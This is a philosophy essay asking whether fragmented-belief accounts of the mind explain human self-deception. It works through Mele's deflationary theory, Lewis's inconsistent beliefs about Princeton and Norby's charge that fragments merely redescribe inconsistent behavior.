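# Does fragmentation explain self-deception or only redescribe inconsistency?

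## What is self-deception, and what is a fragmented mind?

Self-deception is holding a false belief against the evidence because of a motive, often while behaving in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Standard examples include parents who will not believe that their children use drugs and patients who are sure that they are not seriously ill. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), they dispute whether people deceive themselves on purpose, and even whether the resulting state is a belief. One old family of explanations holds that the self-deceiver's mind is in some way divided. The fragmentation account, a related but more modest view, divides only the beliefs. It tries to explain conflicting behavior by sorting an agent's beliefs into fragments that guide behavior in different circumstances, though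 critics doubt that this explains anything.

*Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) describes a man, Sam, who has believed for many years that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair. His evidence used to be good. Sally obviously adored him, showed no sexual interest in other men, condemned affairs and was happy with her family life. Recently, though, she has been coming home late from work about two nights a week and often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that people have seen her with a Mr. Jones at a theater and a local lounge. Sam still believes, falsely, that Sally would never have an affair.

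So far Sam only has a false belief that he ought to have given up. Philosophers often suppose that men like Sam also sincerely assure their friends that their wives are faithful, yet treat their wives with distrust at home. Mele declines to say whether real self-deceivers behave like this, but grants it for the sake of argument. He does not say what form the distrust takes, but Sam might, for example, phone Sally's office on her late evenings and check her account of where she has been. Over dinner with friends, he would call such checking absurd.

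### The static and dynamic puzzles

Let *p* stand for "Sally is faithful." When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows that *p* is false and gets the victim to believe it. If Sam plays both parts, he must believe not-*p* as the deceiver and *p* as the victim. The static puzzle is how one person can believe both *p* and not-*p* at the same time. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* (2013), point out that "Sam believes *p* and does not believe *p*" is a contradiction, so it can't be true of anyone. "Sam believes *p* and also believes not-*p*," which is the description that raises the puzzle, is not a contradiction, although they still find the idea "intuitively jarring if not absurd."

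The dynamic puzzle is how Sam could get into such a state. Deceiving someone seems to be something people do on purpose, and people generally know what they are doing on purpose. Sam would then know that he was talking himself into a falsehood, and that knowledge ought to ruin the plan. A swindler cannot fool a customer who knows exactly what he is up to, and it is hard to see why fooling himself should be easier. Time sometimes helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal acts and fakes diary entries to cover them up, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and believes that she is innocent. Her case is not paradoxical, but Sam has no year in which to forget, and he holds on to his belief while the evidence against it is still coming in.

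Both puzzles come from treating self-deception as ordinary deception in which one person is both deceiver and deceived. A few philosophers accept that model and conclude that self-deception is impossible. Mele rejects it and argues that Sam believes what he does because his wishes bias how he handles the evidence. Others keep at least the idea that the self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, and they must explain how both can persist in one mind.

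### Lewis's beliefs about Princeton

The standard example of beliefs that survive in this way comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) and does not involve deception. Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees.

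The three beliefs cannot all be true. If "roughly" means within 20 degrees, the street runs between 70 and 110 degrees clockwise from north, and the railroad runs within 20 degrees of north on either side. Their directions therefore differ by at least 50 degrees, which is too much for them to be roughly parallel. Any two of the beliefs, however, can be true together.

Lewis used the example to answer a worry about logic. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so if Lewis had believed everything that followed from his three beliefs together, he would have believed that the moon was made of cheese, which he did not. He explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments. A fragment is a group of an agent's beliefs that become available together to guide behavior, while the agent's other beliefs do not. The belief that the street ran east-west belonged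 to one fragment, the belief that the railroad ran north-south belonged to another, and the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Lewis counted himself as believing a sentence if it was true according to at least one fragment. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he did not believe their conjunction or the absurd consequences that follow from it.

This bears on the static puzzle. If *p* belongs to one of Sam's fragments and not-*p* to another, he believes each without believing "*p* and not-*p*."

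Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) adds an account of how Lewis acted on his beliefs while getting around town, which Lewis did not describe himself. When asked which way is north while walking along Nassau Street, Lewis points at right angles to the street. When asked on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. On the street he behaves like someone who thinks that both routes run east-west, and on the train like someone who thinks that both run north-south. Either layout is possible for a town, and his actions in each place make sense given the layout he has in mind there.

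These actions make sense, but not all of them succeed. Lewis later concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest. If they run exactly that way, then when he tries to point north, he points northwest on the street and northeast on the train, each time wrong by 45 degrees. His right-angled walks work well because the belief behind them was true.

Egan uses the case to argue against the simpler proposal that Lewis has a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. Lewis's behavior falls into two patterns, each of them coherent. Someone with one impossible map might instead give up at every corner, choose directions at random or start reading about exotic geometries. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. Lewis uses one page on Nassau Street and another on the train. This seems right as a description of the pattern,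 whereas a single inconsistent map doesn't explain why Lewis's behavior is so orderly in each place.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Discussions of divided minds tend to conflate inconsistent behavior, inconsistent belief, fragmented belief and self-deception. Each can occur without at least one of the others, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

Behavior is inconsistent when no single consistent set of beliefs would make it sensible. For example, Sam vouches for Sally at dinner and checks up on her at night. Such behavior has many possible causes. The person may be lying one of the two times, may have changed his mind in between, or may be going along with something for convenience. Norby's *Against fragmentation* (2014) borrows an example of the last from Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmented belief. Someone says that the man with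 the gold tooth stole his hat, and the listener, who knows that the tooth is not gold, talks as if it were to avoid holding up the conversation. Sam's checking may show only that he suspects he could be wrong, which is how Mele would explain it.

Beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true, and a person can have inconsistent beliefs without having a fragmented mind. Lewis's paper was partly a reply to the logicians Richard Routley and Graham Priest, who suggested that some sentences are both true and false. One candidate is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." Someone they convinced would knowingly accept both that sentence and its negation at once. Lewis thought such a person badly mistaken, but the person's beliefs need not be in separate fragments.

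Fragmented belief does not require inconsistency. Egan's example is Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she does not know, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Lucille is not mistaken about the film, and nothing she believes about it conflicts with her other beliefs. The same piece of information guides her answer to the second question but not to the first.

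Self-deception involves a motive and some resistance to evidence, and Lewis shows neither. Nothing suggests that he wanted Nassau Street to run east-west, and when he finally brought his beliefs together he revised them "straightway." So he has inconsistent beliefs, fragmented beliefs and, on Egan's telling, inconsistent behavior, but he is not self-deceived. Sam, by contrast, keeps his belief because he wants it to be true, even though his friend has practically put the evidence together for him. The story stipulates that Sam is self-deceived, and we are supposing that he also behaves inconsistently. Theorists disagree about whether he also believes that Sally is unfaithful and, if he does, whether that belief sits in a separate fragment.

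A theory that fits Lewis perfectly may therefore explain nothing about Sam. It would also have to explain how Sam's wish affects the fragments and why he does not revise his beliefs as Lewis did.

### Dividing the person and dividing the information

The phrase "divided mind" covers two quite different proposals, which Baghramian and Nicholson name separately. The first, cognitive partitioning, splits the mind into parts that operate quite independently. In the boldest versions, each part is something like a small agent. Baghramian and Nicholson quote the philosopher John King-Farlow, who described a person as "a large, loose sort of committee" whose members question, warn, praise and deceive each other. Amélie Rorty's divided self has comparably independent parts, David Pears's version is more moderate, and Donald Davidson required only a boundary between conflicting attitudes.

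Treating the mind as a committee of agents would resolve both puzzles. One member knows the truth about Sally and hides it from another, much as one person might hide it from someone else. But if a member is enough of an agent to deceive another, it is presumably enough of an agent to deceive itself, and explaining that would take a smaller committee inside it. *A functional analysis of self deception* (2025) raises another objection, that when one agent-like part misleads another, the self does not genuinely deceive itself. Sam's case would then be an ordinary deception between two parts of him.

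The other proposal, which Baghramian and Nicholson call doxastic segregation, separates only the beliefs. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use telephone books to illustrate how information can be present but out of reach. An ordinary telephone book lists subscribers by name, and a reverse telephone book contains the same listings in order of number. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized the reverse book because it let them find at once who had a given number, instead of combing through hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. The two books make the same information available for different purposes. Elga and Rayo think that human memory is often like this. In their model, the fact that a person can use information for one task but not another does not imply that each task has its own mental module, let alone its own agent.

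Fragments in Lewis's sense belong to this thinner proposal. A fragment has no plans of its own and cannot deceive anybody, so the fragmentation account avoids the regress of committees. For the same reason, fragments by themselves do not solve the dynamic puzzle. They may show how Sam's two beliefs can coexist, but no part of him can do the deceiving. A defender has to say either that Sam as a whole somehow carries out the plan without spoiling it, or that there never was a plan.

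A defender who takes the second course tells Sam's story in terms of fragments. Among friends, the fragment containing "Sally is faithful" is active and guides what Sam says. At home on a late evening, a fragment containing "Sally is having an affair" is active and guides what he does. The two are never active together, so he never faces the contradiction. If we remove the word "fragment", we are left with the claim that Sam acts on one belief among friends and on the opposite belief at home. Apart from the assumption that both are beliefs, this is the conflict the story was supposed to explain.

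Lewis wrote that something about how his beliefs were stored or used kept them from appearing all at once, but he did not say what. Norby suspects that there is nothing more to say in such accounts, and that a fragment may serve no purpose "except as an aid to imagination." If he is wrong, we should be able to say what the word "fragment" adds to "he acts on this belief here and not there," both for Sam and for Lewis on his train.

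## Can self-deception be explained without dividing the mind?

Putting "Sally is faithful" and "Sally is having an affair" in separate fragments makes sense only if Sam believes both. Mele thinks Sam probably believes only that she is faithful. Mele's account is deflationary, meaning that it explains self-deception by motivated bias and does not require contradictory beliefs, an intention to deceive oneself or a divided mind. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), which reuses much of his 1997 article, he again sets out to explain self-deception without "mental exotica."

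### How a wish can bias a belief

Mele begins with mistakes that have nothing to do with wishes. People may think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. When they test a hypothesis, they look more for cases that confirm it than for cases that refute it, and they recognize the confirming cases more easily. Mele calls such biases "cold" and proposes that a wish can trigger them. Because Sam wants Sally to be faithful, signs of her devotion seem vivid to him and come easily to mind, and he tries to confirm the hypothesis that she is faithful.

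An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1987) supports the general idea. She had 75 women and 86 men, all undergraduates, read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, which the article associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who had nothing to fear, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When the reported hazards were milder, the women who were heavy consumers were no more skeptical than the others. Perhaps the women with the most to lose looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully. Either way, Mele sees no reason to suppose that they first believed the article and then persuaded themselves that it was wrong.

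He describes four of the ways in which wanting *p* to be true can help someone believe it. The first is to misread evidence against *p* as counting for little. When a journal rejects Don's article, Don decides that the referees missed a subtle point, and only weeks later, in a more impartial mood, does he see that they were right. Similarly, Sam might ask Sally why she is late and settle for her answer. The second is to misread evidence against *p* as evidence for it. Sam might reason that a woman with a lover would hide him, so Sally's appearing at the theater with Mr. Jones suggests that they are just friends. The third is selective attention. The late evenings are unpleasant to think about, so Sam's attention shifts to something else. The fourth is to gather evidence selectively. Sam may investigate, meaning to be fair, and yet find obscure signs of Sally's devotion while missing plainer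 signs of the affair.

Mele answers the dynamic puzzle by saying that Sam can do all of this without planning to deceive himself. He imagines a twelve-year-old, Beth, whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and turns her mind away from the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does this on purpose, because it comforts her. As a result, she comes to believe, falsely, that he cared for her more than for anyone else, though she never set out to believe it.

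A harder problem is why wishes bias some beliefs and not others. Suppose that before Don submitted his article, he wanted it to be ready just as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, and that his evidence was about equally good each time. Yet he spent another week revising the article instead of persuading himself that it was ready. The philosopher William Talbott used such differences to argue that self-deceivers intend, without being aware of it, to bias their own thinking. Mele replies that Don may have cared more about avoiding one mistake than the other. He badly wanted to avoid submitting an unfinished paper, and had little to lose by wrongly blaming the referees.

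The psychologist James Friedrich, commenting on the 1997 article, generalized the point by arguing that people test hypotheses mainly to avoid the mistakes that would harm them most. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes, Mele's account relies heavily on research about hypothesis testing. For Sam, wrongly concluding that Sally has a lover could wreck a happy marriage, whereas wrongly trusting her may seem less terrible. He will therefore demand much stronger evidence of an affair than of innocence. If a jealous husband dreads being fooled more than anything else, the same process can lead him to believe that his faithful wife is cheating, although he does not want it to be true. Mele calls this "twisted" self-deception.

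This is plausible but easy to misuse. If we infer which error Sam feared from what he ended up believing, that fear can't explain the belief. We would have to establish beforehand which errors matter to a person, as Kunda did when she sorted her readers by how much caffeine they consumed. Mele admits that he has no general account of when a wish is bound to bias a belief.

### Sam and the four conditions

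Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring the belief that *p*:

1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on *p*, or seems to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way.
4. The evidence that the person has at the time supports not-*p* more strongly than *p*.

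Mele does not claim that every case of self-deception must meet all four conditions. Someone might search for evidence in such a biased way that the evidence he finds favors *p*. Mele would still call him self-deceived, although his case does not meet the fourth condition.

Sam already believed Sally was faithful when the evidence against it appeared, so "acquiring" has to be read as "keeping" in his case. His belief is false, since Sally's relationship with Jones is not platonic. He explains away the theater, accepts Sally's excuses and avoids thinking about her evenings out, all because he wants her to be faithful. He would have changed his mind if he had looked at the evidence without bias, so the bias sustains his belief.

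The fourth condition is the most open to dispute, because Sam has years of good evidence for Sally's fidelity and only recent evidence against it. Mele would show impartial people everything Sam knows and ask them what it supports. Lynch (2012), in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, quotes a later version of this test, in which the judges must be Sam's "impartial cognitive peers" and think about the matter at least as much as he does. If significantly more of them decide that Sally is having an affair than decide that she is not, Sam's belief goes against his evidence. We are meant to assume that they would.

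Sam can meet all four conditions without ever believing that Sally is unfaithful. In that case the static puzzle does not arise, and there is no conflicting belief to assign to a second fragment.

### Believing one thing and checking anyway

Defenders of dual belief, the view that Sam believes both *p* and not-*p*, usually point to the conflict between what he tells his friends and how he treats his wife, Sally. Mele replies that Sam may believe that Sally is faithful and also believe there is a significant chance he is wrong, so he can suspect an affair without believing she is having one.

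Some arithmetic makes the reply more convincing. Mele allows readers who prefer degrees of belief to take "believes that *p*" to mean having more than 50 percent confidence in it. Suppose Sam is 80 percent confident that Sally is faithful and gives an affair a 20 percent chance. If he thinks that discovering an affair early would be worth a hundred times the trouble of phoning her office, then phoning is worthwhile whenever he puts the chance of an affair above 1 percent. He can sincerely vouch for Sally at dinner and phone her office the next evening without changing his mind in between. The 80 percent and the 20 percent describe the same state of confidence, so they don't need to be in separate parts of his mind. People who are fairly sure that they locked the door go back to check for much the same reason.

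It is a little harder to explain why Sam calls such checking absurd when he is with his friends, since a man who is 80 percent sure ought to find it sensible. But people exaggerate in company, and Sam loses nothing by sounding more certain than he is. This kind of conflicting behavior therefore does not prove dual belief.

### Two experiments that were supposed to show dual belief

The psychologists Gur and Sackeim (1979) claimed to have better evidence. In *Self-deception*, they proposed that a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time and, because of a motive, is unaware of one of them. To find people who met this definition, they played participants recordings of their own and other people's voices and asked whose they were. Meanwhile, they measured the skin's electrical response, which changes when a person is aroused and tends to be different when people hear themselves.

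In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, people who denied that a voice was their own still showed the skin response that goes with recognizing it. They did not appear to know they were mistaken, and correlations suggested that the mistakes had a motive. Gur and Sackeim tested the motive directly in a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, by first arranging for some to succeed at a task and others to fail. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more about other people's. Gur and Sackeim took what people said as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of its opposite.

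Mele doubts the second step. The threshold for a skin response to one's own voice may be lower than the threshold for even an unconscious belief about whose voice it is, so the response could occur without the belief. He reports that Sackeim later granted that it was unclear whether such responses demonstrate belief. Douglas and Gibbins got similar responses when they played people the voices of acquaintances. So even if a skin response did reveal a belief, it might be only the belief that the voice is familiar, which is compatible with believing that it is not one's own. After Sackeim and Gur objected to this criticism, *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985) repeated that their data did not have to involve self-deception.

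Sackeim and Gur replied that Mele seemed to accept only people's own reports as evidence of belief, which would make an unconscious belief impossible to test for. Mele answered that actions and bodily measurements can be evidence of belief, and that he was rejecting only these particular tests. That seems fair. The success and failure treatments are good evidence that motives affect mistakes, but a deflationary account predicts that too. And a slight change in sweating is weak evidence for a fragment, because a fragment is supposed to guide behavior and the participants did nothing with the information.

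The other experiment is harder to dismiss because it involves something people did. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought they had volunteered for research on rapid temperature changes and heart rate. After the first trial, they heard a short lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold water longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. All the students then exercised hard for about a minute and put their arms back in the water.

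Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, report that the vast majority of participants changed their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news. Most of them denied trying to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these people believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had.

Mele accepts nearly all of this, including that many of the students were trying to get a good result, that they had a motive for it and that most of the denials were sincere. He rejects the further claim that they believed "I am trying to shift my tolerance." A student's wish for a healthy heart and her belief that holding out longer would be a sign of one can explain why she keeps her arm in the water, without any belief about what she is trying to do. Mele compares her to a woman who goes to law school because she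 hopes it will win her parents' love, but who believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. The woman's mistake about her motive does not show that she also has a hidden, correct belief about it. The dual-belief reading would follow if people always knew, at some level, what was motivating them, but Quattrone and Tversky did not argue for that.

The student still falsely believes that she was not trying, and Mele thinks she may be self-deceived about this. Prelec and Bodner's theory suggests why she would want to believe it. If she knew that she had held out to get good news, she would have to discount the news, since her extra seconds in the water would reflect her wish as well as the state of her heart. Most people also assume that they can't control how much pain they can stand, which makes the denial easy to believe. In four later experiments, Sloman and colleagues (2010),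 in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told people that speed at tracking dots was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. They found self-deception only when they gave feedback on speed in vague terms instead of exact values. This fits the idea that a wish can shape belief only when the evidence leaves some room for interpretation, though it does not rule out a hidden second belief.

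Neither experiment, then, establishes dual belief. Mele claims no more than that, since he has not shown that the participants lacked the second belief. He ended his 1997 article by challenging readers to produce a convincing case of dual belief, and after reading the commentaries he judged that nobody had.

### Does one false belief fit the behavior?

Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, argues that a mere suspicion cannot explain everything that self-deceivers do. His example, taken from Amélie Rorty, is Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist who ignores or misdescribes her own symptoms, which the most junior premedical student would recognize as signs of an incurable cancer. When her friends try to talk about her condition, she changes the subject. Yet she has begun to draw up a detailed will, although she is young, far from rich and not much of a planner.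 She has also started writing effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewells and urging them to visit soon. Mele holds that she believes there is a significant chance that she has cancer, without believing that she has it.

Porcher asks what state of mind this is supposed to be. If Androvna has two separate beliefs, one that she is well and a weaker one that she is ill, he thinks the static puzzle returns. So he reads Mele as giving her a single belief, "I am well," which she holds with a confidence that moves between 50 and 100 percent as reminders of her illness come and go. But the will and the letters seem to Porcher like the acts of someone who thinks she is probably dying. That would require her confidence to fall below 50 percent at times, and then she would no longer believe that she is well. We would end up attributing to her whichever belief matches her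 behavior at the time. Porcher says that this has "absolutely no explanatory or predictive power," which is close to Norby's complaint about fragments.

Porcher himself proposes that we stop asking which of the two Androvna believes. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, he says that a person can be in between believing something and not believing it, and that we should describe in detail what she is disposed to do, say and feel in various circumstances. This may be the most accurate description of Androvna, but it largely describes what we wanted explained. Porcher leaves how she came to be this way for further work.

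In his argument against Mele, he also infers Androvna's level of confidence too quickly from her actions. A will takes an afternoon or two to write, and dying without one can cause problems for the people left behind. Someone who thought she had a 20 percent chance of dying within the year could sensibly write one while expecting to live. The letters are harder to explain this way, because hinting at farewells would be embarrassing if she turned out to be well. Even so, a frightened person might write them even if she thought her chance of dying was well below 50 percent.

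Another of Porcher's objections seems stronger. He doubts that a wish alone can make someone avoid evidence. If he wants a journal to accept his paper, that wish will not lead him to avoid signs of rejection unless he has somehow registered that rejection is possible. Sackeim and Gur had raised a similar worry when they asked how information could threaten someone who did not already believe it. Mele answers that evidence can threaten Sam even if he does not believe it outweighs the evidence on the other side. This answers Sackeim and Gur, but Mele has to concede part of Porcher's point, because Sam must at least register that the friend's report looks bad.

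### Self-deception by degrees

Lynch accepts this and revises the account. In his version, a person wants *p* to be true and encounters evidence that they recognize as posing some challenge to it. This desire biases how they treat that evidence or look for more, so they are noticeably more convinced of *p* than their evidence warrants. They don't have to be sure of *p*, or even believe it.

Lynch takes this idea from the numbers in Kunda's experiment, which are less dramatic than philosophers' stories. Kunda asked people how convinced they were on a scale from 1 to 6. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine averaged about 3, and everyone else about 3.5. A later replication used a 9-point scale and found averages of 5.6 and 6.72. So the people with something to fear were typically somewhat less convinced than the others, not convinced of the opposite. The averages could hide a few women who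 shifted much more than the rest, but they suggest that a wish usually changes a belief only partly.

If so, we should expect conflicted behavior. A patient who ought to be nearly certain that he is dying, but has talked himself into thinking that it could go either way, may draw up a will in case he dies and book a summer holiday in case he does not. Both actions are reasonable given his confidence, but the confidence itself is unreasonable. His doubts also trouble him in a way they would not trouble a stranger, because his own life is at stake. Lynch can therefore use a single state of mind, without a partition, to explain much of the behavior that Porcher has in mind.

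The drawback of this repair is that it makes self-deception much more common and less striking. On the usual definition a self-deceiver has a false belief, whereas Lynch also counts people who only half believe something, and even people whose favored view happens to be true. Sam is self-deceived on either definition, provided that his confidence in Sally stays high.

Lynch admits that his account does not cover every kind of conflict. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser describes Nicole, who tells her friends and herself that her husband is not having an affair with a certain woman, but goes out of her way to avoid places where she would find them together. Lynch thinks Nicole knows the truth, because people show what they believe by the risks they take, and talking usually carries little risk. He borrows an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, in which a man denies that he is terminally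 ill but takes a powerful drug that would cure the illness and would harm anyone who did not have it. Taking the drug is better evidence of what he believes than his denials are. Lynch calls such people escapists instead of self-deceivers, because they know the truth and avoid thinking about it.

Even if Lynch is only renaming the cases that do not fit his theory, Nicole does not help the defender of dual belief, since on his reading she too has only one belief about the affair, and it is true. The difficult case for Lynch would be someone who took serious risks on *p* in one setting and equally serious risks on not-*p* in another, with no new evidence in between, because no single degree of confidence would explain both. Sam does not fit this description, since he risks little by what he says or by making his phone calls.

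### What Mele says about partitions

Mele allows that someone could have an intention to deceive himself hidden in a "mental partition," but calls the claim that ordinary self-deceivers have such an intention "unwarranted, not incoherent." He also grants that people may have inconsistent beliefs. "We do not always put two and two together," he remarks in a note, much as Lewis said about Nassau Street. Several commentators had argued that the mind has layers or segments that make dual belief possible. Mele did not dispute the segments, but said that he would like to see convincing evidence of dual belief in a self-deceiver.

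Mele does criticize some partitioning theories, and refers readers to his earlier book *Irrationality* (1987). His concern is clear from the opening chapter of *Self-Deception Unmasked*, where he quotes Pears's description of a subsystem "organized like a person" that wants the rest of the mind to form an irrational belief and stops more cautious thoughts from interfering. Mele sets this beside a survey of a million high school seniors, a quarter of whom put themselves in the top 1 percent for getting along with others. It is hard to believe that so many teenagers contain a subsystem with a plan. But this objection does not apply to Lewis's fragments, which have no plans.

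Mele's more general argument does count against a fragmentation account of Sam. He argues that we should not give Sam a second belief when one belief, a wish and some doubt will explain what he does. That is a good reason to leave fragments out of many ordinary cases of self-deception, but it does not support Norby's charge, which Mele does not make here, that the idea of a fragment is empty. If anything, Mele assumes that the fragmentation account has some content, because he treats "Sam also believes that Sally is unfaithful" as a claim that could be true and for which we lack evidence.

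The deflationary account doesn't explain Lewis's case either, because he had no wish that could have biased his beliefs. He also wasn't hedging against a mistake. If he had been 80 percent sure of one layout of Princeton, he would have used it to point north both on the street and on the train.

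## Does saying that a fragment was active explain anything?

Norby gives the fullest statement of the redescription objection, that naming fragments restates conflicting behavior without explaining or predicting it. He thinks fragments explain nothing even in the case of Lewis's map of Princeton, where they look most useful. His paper is about fragmented belief in general and does not discuss self-deception, but if his argument works for Lewis's map, it works for Sam's marriage as well.

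Norby's example is a man called Magellan, whose three beliefs about two streets conflict just as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton did. Some of the directions he gives fit two of the beliefs and others fit the third, and he has never had all three in mind at once.

On what Norby calls the classical view, people behave in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. This lets us predict people's behavior from their beliefs and desires, but it fails for Magellan, because no directions could be right if all three of his beliefs were true. A fragmentation account tries to repair this view by adding that a belief guides behavior only while its fragment is active. Whether the repair works depends on what "active" means.

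### An empty law

Norby argues that the repaired view is trivial:

1. If you believe that *p*, then whenever the fragment containing that belief is active, you are disposed to reason and behave as if *p* is true. Norby calls this the fragmented belief law.
2. For a fragment to be active is just for the beliefs in it to guide your behavior.
3. For beliefs to guide your behavior is, at least in part, for you to be disposed to reason and behave as if they are true.
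4. So in the law we can replace "the fragment is active" with "you are disposed to behave as if the beliefs in the fragment are true."
5. Since *p* is one of those beliefs, the law comes down to this: when you are disposed to act as if *p*, you are disposed to act as if *p*.

Fragmentationists say that Lewis points along the tracks when he is on the train because the fragment in which the railroad runs north-south is active there. But so far, the only evidence that this fragment is active is that he points along the tracks. If "active" means only that he behaves this way, then saying the fragment is active doesn't explain his behavior.

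The reasoning is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. The premise most open to challenge is that being active consists in guiding behavior. Norby defends it by saying that there is no other notion of what it is for a belief to be active, but he grants in a footnote that cognitive scientists have one and have made nontrivial findings about what makes a piece of knowledge active. He doubts that a fragmentation account can adopt their notion, because people can activate a piece of knowledge without using it, so the fragmented belief law would be false if "active" had that meaning.

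But a law that could be false is not empty. If psychologists can detect activation separately from the behavior it is meant to explain, a defender can weaken the law to the claim that active beliefs usually guide behavior, which evidence could support or undermine. For example, a psychologist might put Lewis on the train and measure how quickly he recognizes words connected with each layout of the town. Recognizing words is also behavior, but it is not the behavior we wanted to explain.

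In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that fragments are separate data structures in which the mind stores information, and that a person's surroundings help determine which one the mind activates. On their view, a fragment exists even when nobody is acting on it. Saying that it was active can help explain behavior, because its activation comes before the behavior and helps cause it. They base this theory largely on experiments about memory and learning.

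In *The Fragmented Mind*, a review of the collection in which their chapter appeared, Aronowitz (2023) argues that the threat of triviality applies to only one of two families of views. Some contributors hold that having a fragment is just being disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs. They risk adding fragments until they are merely listing what a person does. Contributors who think of fragments as real structures don't face this risk, since on their view there is a fact about how many fragments a person has. Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, likewise argues that fragmentation undermines the explanatory power of "naïve dispositionalism," roughly the view that to believe something is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

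Aronowitz seems right that the claim is no longer trivial, because if Sam really has two data structures in his head, that is a fact about him that goes beyond his behavior. But we would still need a reason to think that he has them. If our only reason is that he vouches for Sally at dinner and checks up on her at home, the claim is unsupported and doesn't help us predict anything else about him.

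### Does memory contain anything like a fragment?

Norby considered the divisions that psychologists recognize, and he doubts that any of them will serve as fragments. He asks us to think of beliefs as stored memories. How easily we retrieve a memory depends on how recently and how often we have retrieved it, and on whether something in front of us cues it. You might fail to recall the capital of Oregon until someone shows you the letters "Sal." Such cues can affect one memory and not another, even when both belong to the same memory system.

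Psychologists widely accept that separate systems support our knowledge of animals and our knowledge of inanimate things such as tools. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might bring her beliefs about octopuses to mind while her ideas about spiders stay inactive. She would then be in Magellan's position, although all three beliefs may belong to the animal system. A fragmentationist would have to draw a boundary within that system, where psychologists have found none. Norby also rules out networks of associated ideas, because their links can be temporary, dependent on context, and stronger in one direction than the other.

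Johnston's UCLA doctoral dissertation, *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (2022), puts the problem slightly differently. Psychologists' divisions tend to sort beliefs by subject matter, but the beliefs that fragmentationists want to separate are usually about the same thing. Lewis's conflicting beliefs, for instance, are all about the layout of one small town.

This is good evidence that fragments are not the large memory systems that psychologists already know about. It is weaker evidence that there are no fragments, since the philosophers Norby criticizes had said very little about what fragments were. His examples even help them in one way, because the letters "Sal" and the picture of the octopus are conditions that we can identify before we see what the person does, and the fragmented belief law had no such conditions. The examples don't show whether a cue revives a single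 memory or a whole group of them.

### If we know the conditions, why mention the fragment?

Norby anticipates that a defender will state in the law the conditions that activate each fragment. Suppose psychologists find that Lewis takes the railroad to run north-south whenever he is on the train, and takes the street to run east-west whenever he is walking along it. We can now predict where he will point, but the prediction depends on whether he is on the train or on the street, and we could remove every mention of fragments without losing it. On this argument, a fragmentation account is empty if it omits the conditions and redundant if it includes them.

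Toribio (2021), in *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, poses a similar dilemma about people whose biased reactions conflict with the opinions they sincerely express. If we think of beliefs as dispositions, fragmentation only restates the conflict. If we think of them as representations stored in the mind, a difference in what the person can access explains the conflict, and fragmentation does not.

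Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a mind with two databases that can open only one at a time and a mind with one database that can reach only half its contents. They also admit they have "absolutely no idea" how to find out whether a failure of access comes from a bad search or badly organized information.

The shop example suggests that mentioning fragments is not redundant when one condition makes many beliefs available together. If the shop sells only bread, anyone who knows that it sells bread from eight to five doesn't need the word "open." But if it also sells milk, stamps and newspapers during the same hours, the word is useful, because someone who sees a customer leaving with a newspaper can infer that milk is available too. The word would be useless again if every item had its own hours.

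Norby's derivation ends with a sentence that mentions only *p*, so it leaves no room for the fragment's other beliefs to play a part in the explanation. Under a more substantial law, when one belief in a fragment begins to guide someone, the others become available too. This law might turn out to be false, so it isn't a tautology, and it is more than a list of conditions. Toribio could still say that access explains everything here, but a defender of fragmentation can agree. If a fragment is a group of beliefs that become available together, it is a pattern of access, whether or not the brain stores the group separately.

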